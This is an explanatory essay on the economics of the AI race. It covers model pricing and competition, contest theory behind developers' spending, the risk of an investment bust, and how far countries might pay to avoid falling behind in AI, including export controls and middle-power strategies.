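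Competition between AI developers helps explain why users pay so little. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) considers workers whose skill ranges from 0 to 1. The paper assumes that an AI model raises anyone below its skill level to that level and does nothing for anyone above it.

If an AI model performs at level 0.80 and costs nothing to run, a worker at 0.30 gains 0.50 from it and would pay up to that amount, while an expert at 0.90 would pay nothing. A developer with no competitors earns the most by charging 0.40 if workers' skills are evenly spread.

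Now a second developer offers a model at level 0.78 for free. The worker at 0.30 can gain 0.48 without paying, so they will pay less than 0.02 for the better model, even though it is worth 0.50 to them. If the leader charges slightly less than 0.02, every customer prefers its model. The leader then wins the whole market with only a small lead, but at a twentieth of the price a monopolist would charge.

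Real buyers are less uniform than the workers in this model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading AI models changed often and that none dominated across different uses. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the market has also become less concentrated. A standard index of concentration, which would be 10,000 for a monopoly, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is like going from slightly more than two equal competitors to nearly five. Companies with small leads attract customers, but so far none has won the whole market.

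### Switching and cheaper models

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that "willingness to pay is not the price." A business can often switch AI providers by changing a setting, whereas a Facebook user who switched would leave their friends behind. If the leading developers raised their prices, many customers could move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The paper's example is the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, which cost $1.15 per million output tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes), compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

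Open models can hold prices down even if few customers use them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a credible alternative limits what a developer can charge, as the free model did in the example above. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of similar intelligence, and that the price of a given level of intelligence had fallen about a thousandfold.

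Yet many customers still choose closed models over cheaper open ones. OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers can easily send requests to different AI models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of its tokens, according to data in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90 percent as well. Some customers may need the extra performance, and others may not want to lose their chat history or rebuild their software.

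Researchers disagree about how strongly users respond to price. In *State of AI* (2026), a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But this compares different AI models, and the cheaper ones are often weaker, so it doesn't show what would happen if one model's price fell. Demirer and colleagues estimate that use rises slightly more than 10 percent when the price falls 10 percent. Individual subscribers may be sensitive to price too. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 44 percent of 69 paying ChatGPT users would keep their plan after a hypothetical 25 percent price increase, while 20 percent would switch to a competitor.

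During 2026, some large companies turned to cheaper models because their AI bills were rising. Tinder's projected annual AI spending rose from $1 million in January to $10 million by July, and the company has begun moving some requests to open models. AT&T runs about 40 percent of its AI work on open models and aims for 70 percent within a year. Both examples come from a Financial Times report described in 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) reports that other companies have set usage caps or gone back to older models. By June, OpenRouter's customers were using more tokens from Chinese models than from American ones.

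OpenRouter's data probably overstate the shift, because it attracts customers who like to compare models. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found in August that open models were still far from the norm in large companies, many of which were only experimenting with them. When prices fall, some firms also buy better AI instead of saving money. The typical intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

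### When is second-best good enough?

Tinder's chief technology officer estimates that today's leading models are already good enough for about 90 percent of the company's tasks. Once a model can do a task reliably, a smarter one adds little. It also adds little when something else is slowing the work down. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that uses AI to look for fraud. An older model can already flag suspicious returns, but officials still have to justify each decision legally and deal with appeals.

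Firms and people are less willing to accept second-best AI when their results are compared directly with their rivals'. A company that uses AI to sort invoices needs them sorted correctly, and it hardly matters whether a competitor uses a smarter model. But a trading firm that spots an opportunity second may earn nothing from it, and a security team needs to find a flaw before an attacker does. Similarly, a student graded by rank needs AI at least as good as what the other students have.

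Buyers seem to divide by how much they gain from AI. In the model in *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, users who gain little take the cheap open version, while those who gain a lot stay with the premium one. Actual prices also suggest that some buyers still want the best models. Du found that prices halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.6 years for mid-range ones, but follow no clear downward trend for the most advanced.

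Cheaper models keep the leader's price down only while they are available and not too far behind. If the free alternative in the example above were at level 0.60 instead of 0.78, the leader could charge almost 0.20, ten times as much. The same would happen if a government cut off access to the closest substitute.

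## Why do AI developers spend so much to be first?

Developers spend enormous sums to have a slightly better AI model, even though customers pay little extra for it when a cheap one is nearly as good. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over the next five years. Part of that money meets growing demand. The rest goes toward competing for a position that rivals also want, and economists have a well-developed theory of how much people spend on such contests.

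### What developers spend and earn

Estimates of capital spending on AI (chips, data centers and other long-lived equipment) vary. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) puts it at more than $800 billion in the United States in 2026. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel told the podcaster Dwarkesh that it is slightly over $1 trillion in 2026 and will be about $2 trillion in 2027. Much of this money comes from cloud companies, which build data centers and rent computing power to developers.

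Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts of computing power and will each end it with more than 5. Together they are taking about 30 percent of the world's new computing power this year, and they have signed contracts that would raise their share to between 40 and 50 percent next year.

Their revenue is growing quickly too. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $44 billion in May 2026, according to Graylin. Patel estimates that a megawatt of computing power costs a developer $10 million to $15 million a year, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt that serves customers. He says Anthropic began making a profit in the second quarter of 2026. Patel's figures are an analyst's estimates, not audited accounts.

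Developers also give up sales to get a lead, by using computing power for research that could serve customers. In the Dwarkesh interview, Patel says about 40 percent of their computing power serves customers, 50 percent runs experiments, and 10 percent builds the next model. If each megawatt serving customers earns $50 million a year, a developer that moved a tenth of its 5 gigawatts from customers to research would give up $25 billion a year. Patel expects developers to keep shifting computing power toward research because they think a better model later is worth more than the sales they lose now.

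### Contests in which the losers pay too

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100 to each of them. Whoever spends more wins, and the loser doesn't get its money back. Neither can settle on a fixed amount. If one always spent 50, the other would spend 51 and win. They would keep outbidding each other until they got close to 100. At that point one would do better to spend nothing, and then the other could win by spending almost nothing.

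The only stable outcome is for each developer to choose its spending at random, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. A developer that spends 70 then has a 70 percent chance of winning 100, so on average it gets back what it spent. Each spends 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize. Economists call this rent dissipation, meaning that competitors use up a prize's value in trying to win it. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) proves that any number of equal bidders will together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth, and that none of them can expect a profit. In a single contest they may spend more than the prize is worth, and with two bidders this happens half the time.

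Spending the most doesn't guarantee the best AI, however, so the race can also be modeled as a lottery in which a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If *n* equal rivals compete for a prize *V*, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². With three rivals and a prize of 100, each spends about 22. At that level, one more unit of spending would raise a rival's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth the one unit spent.

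| Equal rivals for a prize of 100 | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

The example so far assumes that losers get nothing. If the winner still gets 100 but each loser gets 60, a rival gains only 40 by winning, and three rivals together spend 27 instead of 67. If everyone's reward then rose by another 1,000, they would still spend 27. We therefore can't predict how hard developers will race from the size of the AI market alone. They would race harder for a small market in which second place earns nothing than for an enormous one in which it earns almost as much as first.

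Developers also race harder when they are evenly matched. Suppose the bigger spender always wins, but the prize is worth 100 to one developer and only 60 to the other, perhaps because the second would make less money from the same AI. Baye and colleagues show that the stronger developer never needs to spend more than 60, and that the weaker one spends nothing 40 percent of the time. Together they spend 48 on average, less than two developers would spend if both valued the prize at 60. The stronger one can expect to gain 40 after its spending, which is the difference between the two values. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, showed that this reduction in spending depends on rivals knowing each other's strength. AI developers often don't, since they keep some of their best models to themselves.

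### When is a research race too fast?

Research spending also brings the prize closer, unlike bids in an auction, where the prize already exists. That can benefit everyone, so we can't treat all of the spending as waste.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modeled a race between identical firms that invest in research. Each firm finishes at a random date, which tends to be earlier if it invests more, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. A firm that invests more lowers its rivals' chances but ignores their loss, so every firm invests more than would be best for the group. Too many firms also enter the race. Each extra rival makes the others invest slightly less, but the invention still arrives sooner.

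Loury assumed that losers get nothing. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, compared that case with one in which the loser can copy the invention immediately for free. Two firms choose how hard to work, and doubling their effort quadruples its cost. The effort levels in his example imply these average waits for the invention:

| | Firms compete | Firms do what is best for both together |
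|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 3.0 years | 5.9 years |
| Loser copies for free | 6.9 years | 3.9 years |

When the winner takes everything, two competing firms work about twice as hard as they should and spend nearly four times as much per year. When copying is free, they work about half as hard as they should, because each would rather let the other do the work. For the same total reward, their effort is exactly right when the winner gets about 69 percent and the loser 31 percent.

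This comparison counts only what the two firms earn, but customers usually gain as well. By Doraszelski's numbers, even a winner-take-all race is too slow if the invention's value to society is more than about three times the winner's prize. He cites a 1977 study of 17 industrial innovations, in which the median annual return was 56 percent for society and 25 percent for the innovating firm.

Other models differ on which effect is stronger. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found that competition in research can push innovation past the best level for society, with firms working too fast and taking too few risks. But in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz described a market that does less research than is best for society. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of a developer's profit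 comes from its rivals and how much of the benefit goes to other people.

Suppose an AI developer earns 50 a year from its model, and a rival releases one that is worth 10 more to customers. If the rival takes over the whole business at the old price, it gains at least 50 while society gains only 10. But if the old leader cuts its price to keep its customers, they save the 50, and the rival can charge at most 10 for its better model. Strong price competition therefore removes much of the reward for taking a rival's business. On commercial benefits alone, today's developers may not be spending too much. Whether they are overspending depends on whether the competition will last and on the dangers of going fast, which these economic models leave out.

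### Could one developer pull away?

Many people expect frontier AI to become winner-take-most, meaning that a small lead brings most of the reward. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) presents a model that includes the risk of catastrophe and assumes that the reward for second place is about zero. The model isn't evidence for that assumption, but there are four main reasons to think it might be true.

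AI that speeds up AI research would matter most. A leader could use its best model to build the next one, and that model to build another. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, an article on competition between AI developers, warns that this could let a leading developer "pull far ahead of competitors." This could happen even if the lead stays the same length in months. If a rival stays six months behind while AI doubles the speed of research, those six months contain a year's worth of progress at the old speed. But the rival gets the same boost six months later, so it falls out of the race only if the leader uses the better AI to take the rival's customers, funding or computing power.

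AI developers already compete partly by buying up computing power. A developer that earns $50 million from a megawatt can pay more for it than one that earns $15 million, then use it to improve its model and earn still more. In the Dwarkesh interview, Patel predicts that if current trends continue, OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. He says the price could stop them, because other companies can already make money at today's prices, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay perhaps $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get that much.

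More computing power also gives developers less of a lead than we might expect. Patel says the leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each. Anthropic will have at least 25 times as much by the end of the year, yet he judges that the Chinese models are not far behind. One reason is that Anthropic's largest training runs used less than 200 megawatts at a time. The rest of its research computing went into experiments, and rivals can partly learn from the results without repeating the work.

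User data could also help the leader. People who use a model show its developer where it fails, so a popular model may improve faster and attract even more users. INET lists this feedback loop among the forces that could concentrate the market, along with users' reluctance to leave a system they are used to. So far, though, many customers have switched between models easily.

The last reason is control of the other assets an AI company needs. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, think patents and secrecy are unlikely to keep new developers out for long, but they identify six assets that could, including computing power, private data, systems for serving models to users, and safety procedures. They expect a few large companies to control these assets and newcomers to be left building applications on top, as happened with smartphones. In December 2025, the former telecoms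 regulator Tom Wheeler warned that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025).

If Azoulay and colleagues are right, several companies will share the prize, and a company that owns the right assets could do well without being first. Coming first rather than second would then matter less, but the last company in the group could still earn far more than the first one outside it. Developers would therefore spend heavily to stay in the group.

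### What keeps rivals close?

According to INET, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4 by October 2024, 19 months after OpenAI released it. In that time, OpenAI cut the price of its models' output by 92 percent. Graylin reports that the coding tool Cursor's ranking of models had a new leader nearly every month in 2025.

Rivals catch up because they can hire each other's staff, read published research and copy what evidently works. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and their low prices already limit what the leaders can charge.

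Prices also fall quickly. Graylin reports that the price per token for models of the same quality is falling more than tenfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10 today would cost less than $1 in a year. Each lead is worth less as a result, because the developer can charge high prices for only a few months. But the developer also has to keep paying for new leads to keep its prices up, so total spending may not fall.

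The market for model use doesn't look winner-take-most yet. It is about as concentrated as a market with five equal competitors, and customers switch between developers. But if AI starts to speed up research much more than it does now, whoever leads at that point might keep the lead, and nobody knows when that point will come. A developer that believes this has a reason to be ahead at all times, even when being ahead brings in little extra money.

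Developers also have motives besides profit. Tan points out that the heads of several AI companies have justified racing by saying that AI will be safer or better governed if they build it first. Anyone who believes this about their own company will think being first is worth more than the money it brings.

### Will the profits arrive?

Graylin, who has worked in technology for 35 years and advises governments on AI, argues that the prize for building AGI first is an illusion. He says many developers and investors expect the winner to collect roughly what the world now pays white-collar workers, about $30 trillion a year. He cites a stock-market filing in which SpaceX estimates its potential market at $28.5 trillion, about 80 percent of it in business applications.

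His main historical example is Cisco, which made networking equipment for the early internet. In March 2000 it was the world's most valuable company, at about $555 billion. Its shares then fell by more than 85 percent and didn't recover until December 2025. Investors had paid too much for them, even though Cisco's revenue went on to grow and the internet became as important as they had expected.

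Graylin expects most of the gains from AI to go to the businesses that use it, and then to their customers through lower prices. He and his colleagues studied 51 companies that had successfully adopted AI, and found that the results depended on how each company reorganized its work, not on which model it used. The typical productivity gain was 71 percent where the AI worked alone and passed only difficult cases to people, compared with 30 percent where people had to approve its work. The AI's developer gets none of that gain unless it can charge more.

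Patel is much more optimistic than Graylin about developers' revenue, but he agrees that users have kept most of the value so far. He believes the trading firm Jane Street, for example, makes far more money from Anthropic's models than Anthropic makes from Jane Street. Graylin also wrote in June 2026 that developers themselves didn't expect real profits for three or four years, but Patel says Anthropic was already profitable that quarter.

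Developers also need far less than $30 trillion a year. If investors put in the $7 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects and want a 10 percent annual return, and the equipment lasts five years, they would need about $1.85 trillion a year after running costs, or 6 percent of the world's white-collar wages. AI companies could let users keep more than nine-tenths of the value and still repay the investment.

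The wage bill is a poor measure of the prize, because AI will make the same work cheaper. In Graylin's comparison, if every bakery could make ten times as much bread at the same cost, the price of a loaf would fall from $4 to about 40 cents, and the bakeries wouldn't be ten times as rich. If the price of white-collar work also fell by 90 percent, today's $30 trillion of work would cost $3 trillion, and investors would need more than 60 percent of that. People would buy much more of this work at the lower price, but nobody knows how much more.

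Graylin's argument therefore convincingly counters the idea that one company will collect the world's wages, but it doesn't show that the investment will fail. It also doesn't settle whether being first will be much more profitable than being second, which determines how hard developers race. If developers came to agree with Graylin that it won't be, they would have less reason to spend so much.

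### Who loses if developers are overpaying?

If three equal developers believe a prize is worth 100, together they will spend 67 on it in the lottery-like contest. If it turns out to be worth only 40, they lose 27. In the harsher contest, where the biggest spender always wins, they lose 60. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because each developer spends a sensible amount given what it believes and what the others are spending. A developer that doubts the prize is worth that much can't get its rivals to stop by dropping out.

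When developers compete for scarce computing power, they drive up its price, and profits shift from them to its owners. Patel says SpaceX has rented out computing power for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, well above the usual $10 million to $15 million, and could recover the cost of building it within a year. He expects chipmakers and memory companies to raise their prices too. Developers might therefore spend as much as the prize is worth, with a large part of that money becoming their suppliers' profits. That part would be a transfer, not a loss to the world as a whole.

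If AI revenue fell short of expectations, the suppliers would lose money as well. Patel explains in the Dwarkesh interview that cloud companies usually sign a customer before building a data center, then borrow against the contract to pay for it. If a developer couldn't pay, the cloud company and its lenders would bear the loss. Some cloud companies also own stakes in the developers they supply. Gains on stakes in private AI companies made up nearly 60 percent of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026, according to Graylin, and those gains could reverse.

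Many people who never chose to invest in AI would share the losses from a crash. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* predicts that a crash would spread through electricity prices, the federal budget and the index funds in Americans' retirement accounts. More of the risk will pass to the public if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares on the stock market. Mills reported in September that both were preparing to do so at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that they would have to keep releasing better models to justify those valuations.

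After earlier crashes, the public at least got cheap use of what investors had built. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the conditions that spread those benefits are missing this time, although open-weight models could remain useful to everyone. Wheeler warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that the dominant companies could absorb their weaker rivals, as happened with the railroads. The survivors would face less price competition and could earn some of the profits that the race had failed to bring them.

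## Why might a state give up a large share of its wealth to avoid falling behind?

If an AI developer loses the race, its investors lose money and its staff find other jobs, but the citizens of a country that falls behind can't leave so easily. Their government may fear that the economy will never catch up, though that fear alone usually justifies a fairly small payment. It may also fear that a stronger rival will force it to give up land, resources or its independence, which can justify a very large payment, but only if the danger is likely.

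### How a fixed lag grows

Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, but one is always behind the other. If the lag is one year, the follower's income today equals the leader's income a year ago. The table shows how far this puts the follower's income below the leader's.

| Growth in both countries | Two-month lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
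| 30% a year | 4% | 12% | 23% |
| Doubling every year | 11% | 29% | 50% |
| Doubling every six months | 21% | 50% | 75% |

If the 30 percent growth compounds continuously instead of once a year, a follower one year behind has 26 percent less income than the leader. At today's growth rates, hardly anyone would notice a one-year lag. If economies doubled every six months, the same lag would leave the follower with a quarter of the leader's income.

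However, the follower's people get every improvement a year late rather than losing three-quarters of what they had. They would wait just as long if the leader waited too. In the terms of the two-country example, closing the lag would bring the follower only own gain, *g*, and no shifted wealth, *t*.

A faster boom also ends sooner. Suppose AI raises incomes tenfold and growth then returns to normal. If incomes double every six months, the boom lasts about 20 months. A follower one year behind has up to 75 percent less income than the leader, but catches up a year after the leader's boom ends. At 30 percent annual growth, the boom lasts almost nine years, and the follower is never more than 23 percent behind. With logarithmic utility and a 4 percent discount rate, avoiding the one-year lag is worth about 8 percent of the follower's future consumption in the fast boom and 7 percent in the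 slow one. It would be worth the full 75 or 23 percent only if growth stayed that fast forever.

These figures assume that peace and trade continue. A rival with four times the income could outbid the follower for raw materials, or build four times as many weapons while spending the same share of its income.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has examined whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly everything without attacking anyone. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and when two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI could do all human work, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, so the biggest economy would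 grow fastest.

Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's. At 3 percent growth, that puts it 14 years ahead. If both later follow the same growth path until economies double every two years, the leader will still be 14 years ahead, but 14 years will then contain seven doublings, so its economy will be 128 times as large as the rival's.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade with each other grow as a group. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it tried to grow alone, the countries producing the other three-quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States above that threshold. Britain's share rose about eightfold around the Industrial Revolution,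 and a similar change would give the United States about 70 percent. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and started from 1 percent. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson imagines that an end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. A leading country might accept that if its economy would recover within a year or two. It might also get better terms by threatening to end trade, without ever having to do it.

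The objection he takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader. Inventing something takes far more work than imitating it, and AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American companies would earn a great deal by selling AI that helped German factories build robots, but the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make its own companies rich.

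A critic replied that people without comparable AI would still copy at human speed, so if the leader were inventing things 100 times as fast as today, its products would be obsolete by the time anyone had taken them apart. Davidson accepted that German firms using Chinese AI might not catch up if that AI were six months behind. But he pointed out that they could also buy American AI, as long as several American developers were competing for customers.

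He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks it would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Such a lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim most of the energy and materials in space.

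Other countries' prospects therefore depend heavily on whether they can keep buying the leader's technology. Countries that can will fall behind for a time but still grow quickly, while those that can't will also lose much of the growth that AI would have brought them.

### Ten years late

The lag could be much longer in poor countries. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) estimates how much a ten-year delay would harm the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China.

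In the model, a person or a machine does each task in the economy. AI increases the share that machines do, slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain. In rich countries, machines do every task within 15 years, and growth rises to 18 percent a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later.

The main reason for the delay is that machines save less money where wages are low. If a robot costs $50,000 a year, an employer in Seattle can save $15,000 by using it to replace a worker who costs $65,000. An employer in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000, would lose $48,000 and so has to wait for robots to get cheaper. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the wait is about ten years. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans and often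 lack reliable electricity. The ten-year figure is also based on history. Computers and cellphones arrived in poor countries 6 to 8 years after they arrived in rich ones, and smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

After 25 years, average income in the poor countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. This matches the simple lag calculation, since an economy growing at 18 percent a year becomes about five times as large in ten years. The lost income totals $1.2 quadrillion when discounted at 4 percent a year. Each year of faster adoption is worth about $42.6 trillion, more than a third of what the world now produces in a year. That is about $7,900 per person, in countries where the average income is $4,200.

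The $42.6 trillion is what poor countries would gain without the lag, and none of it is taken from other countries. Coefficient Giving compares the same countries with and without the lag, and keeps rich countries on the same path in both cases. Its model leaves out trade and war, so no wealth moves from one country to another. Poor countries couldn't get most of this gain by paying for early access to frontier AI, because the newest models already reach them quickly. The delay comes from low wages, expensive credit and missing infrastructure.

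The estimate also depends on robots learning to do nearly all physical work. If AI automated only office work, poor countries could specialize in physical work and sell their goods to rich ones. Growth could also be much slower than 18 percent. In a rapid-progress scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts predicted growth of about 5 percent a year in 2050. At that rate, a ten-year lag would leave a country 39 percent behind instead of 80 percent. But Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, argued that the lag might never end. Many countries still haven't fully adopted electricity, and AI could take away the low-wage factory work that helped a few poor countries get rich.

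### The fear of coercion

A country that is far behind economically can still be comfortable, but it may not be safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the military case for staying ahead in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, using the 1991 Gulf War as his main comparison. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided bombs, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

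AI could create a similar lead if it greatly sped up military research. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two months would equal 20 months. He thinks a few months might be enough for such a lead if AI improved very suddenly during that time.

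He even expects that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. The leader might locate hidden submarines, send in swarms of tiny drones and shoot down any remaining missiles. His argument depends heavily on this step, because a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would be very hard to coerce, however far behind it was. It is also the least certain step. The coalition in the Gulf War had already built its weapons and trained with them, whereas a country with better designs would still need to test them and produce them in large numbers. Its rival could use that time to hide its weapons or build more.

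Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, made a similar point about civilian inventions in a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Tom Reed. If a new product takes 24 months to manufacture and ship, inventing it a few months early makes little difference. Cyberattacks are an exception, since they need no factories. Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that early media reports suggested the US National Security Agency might already be using Anthropic's Mythos for attacks while adversaries had no access to it.

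Suppose a government believes that falling behind would expose it to coercion. How much should it pay to avoid that? With logarithmic utility, if there is a chance *p* of losing a share *s* of everything the country has, the most it should pay is

x = 1 − (1 − s)^p

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that paying removes the danger completely.

| Chance of coercion if the country falls behind | It would lose half of what it has | It would lose nine-tenths |
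|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 10% | 7% | 21% |
| 50% | 29% | 68% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% |

A government would give up most of the country's wealth only if it thought a near-total loss was likely. A 1 percent chance of losing nine-tenths of that wealth justifies paying just 2 percent of it. The size of the loss is also uncertain, and depends partly on whether citizens would keep their property under a stronger foreign power. Rulers might lose their positions or their lives even if citizens kept everything, so they may be willing to pay more than their citizens would.

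Governments disagree about these chances because they disagree about what AI will be able to do. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that anyone who expects AI to be decisive in war will want to build it first and keep it from others. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, agrees that superintelligence would transform geopolitics but warns that it "is not a given".

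### What states have paid in wars

Governments spend enormous amounts when they think their survival is at stake. In 1943, the United States and Japan each spent close to half of their national income on the military, according to *Costly cogs of war* (1998), a Times Higher Education review of a book on the economics of the Second World War. Britain spent more than half, and Germany and the Soviet Union about two-thirds.

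Ukraine is the clearest recent case. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) estimates that Ukraine spent 40 percent of its GDP on its military in 2025, up from 3.7 percent in 2016.

| | Military spending in 2025, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Ukraine | 40% |
| Israel | 7.8% |
| Russia | 7.5% |
| United States | 3.1% |
| Taiwan | 2.1% |
| China | 1.7% |
| World | 2.5% |

These are shares of one year's income. At a 4 percent discount rate, a country's whole future income is worth 25 times its annual income. Four years of spending at Ukraine's 2025 level would use up 1.6 years' income, or about 6 percent of the country's future income. Four years at the German and Soviet level of 1943 would use up about 11 percent. So even total war doesn't show a state spending most of its wealth, though military budgets leave out the deaths and destruction, and the countries might have been willing to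 pay much more.

Taiwan shows how much less a government may spend on its military when war is only a possibility. China's military drills around the island became more complex in 2025, and Taiwan responded with its largest increase in military spending since at least 1988, which brought the total to 2.1 percent of GDP. The government has pledged to reach 5 percent by 2030, still far below Ukraine's share.

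### Who could get frontier AI in 2026?

Until 2026, most countries could buy frontier AI. In April, Anthropic first offered Mythos to selected organizations, all of them in the United States. Leicht reports that when the company wanted to add more organizations, the US government objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. By late May, a handful of American firms had been using the most capable model for two months, while the rest of the world was still waiting for access. OpenAI also limited the release of its cybersecurity model.

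Anthropic later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks afterward, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos and from Fable, a more limited public version. The government used its export control powers, which normally apply to goods such as weapons and advanced chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the order led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to June 12 and the models' return to July 1.

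The cut-off lasted less than three weeks, too short to do much economic damage, but it showed that a government could end other countries' access overnight. Leicht expects more restrictions even if Washington never issues another such order. Developers want to stop rivals from training cheaper models on their output, and because computing power is scarce, serving one customer can mean turning away another. Washington could also withhold AI to win unrelated disputes, as it has done with intelligence sharing.

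China faces tighter limits. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips they weren't allowed to import by renting them in overseas data centers. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

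The rule costs American chipmakers and cloud companies some sales, so the US government is already giving up some national income to keep its lead. Davidson thought a country would need to make this kind of effort to outgrow the rest.

### What can middle powers do?

Middle powers, here meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China, have money and industry but no leading AI developer. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), argues that their best strategy depends on how fast AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four possible worlds, which the article calls Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

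In Chokepoint World, the most dangerous scenario for middle powers, progress is fast, the gap is large, and the United States has the means and motive to restrict the best models. A country's best protection is to make something that American AI companies can't do without. Winter-Levy considers this valuable in almost every possible future. Taiwan made a successful bet of this kind when it invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

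If cheap models stay close to the best ones, countries can buy all the AI they need and have more to gain from using it well. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think using AI well is the race that middle powers can win. They recommend focusing on bringing frontier AI into government and business.

Countries need access to AI to use it well, and Leicht mainly proposes that they trade for it. American developers are short of sites and electricity for data centers. Other countries could provide both in return for a guaranteed share of the AI that runs there. If a developer broke the deal, the host country could cut off power to a very expensive data center. Countries could also specialize in things that will stay scarce. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea makes the memory, and Germany, Italy and Japan have the skilled manufacturing needed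 to turn AI's designs into products.

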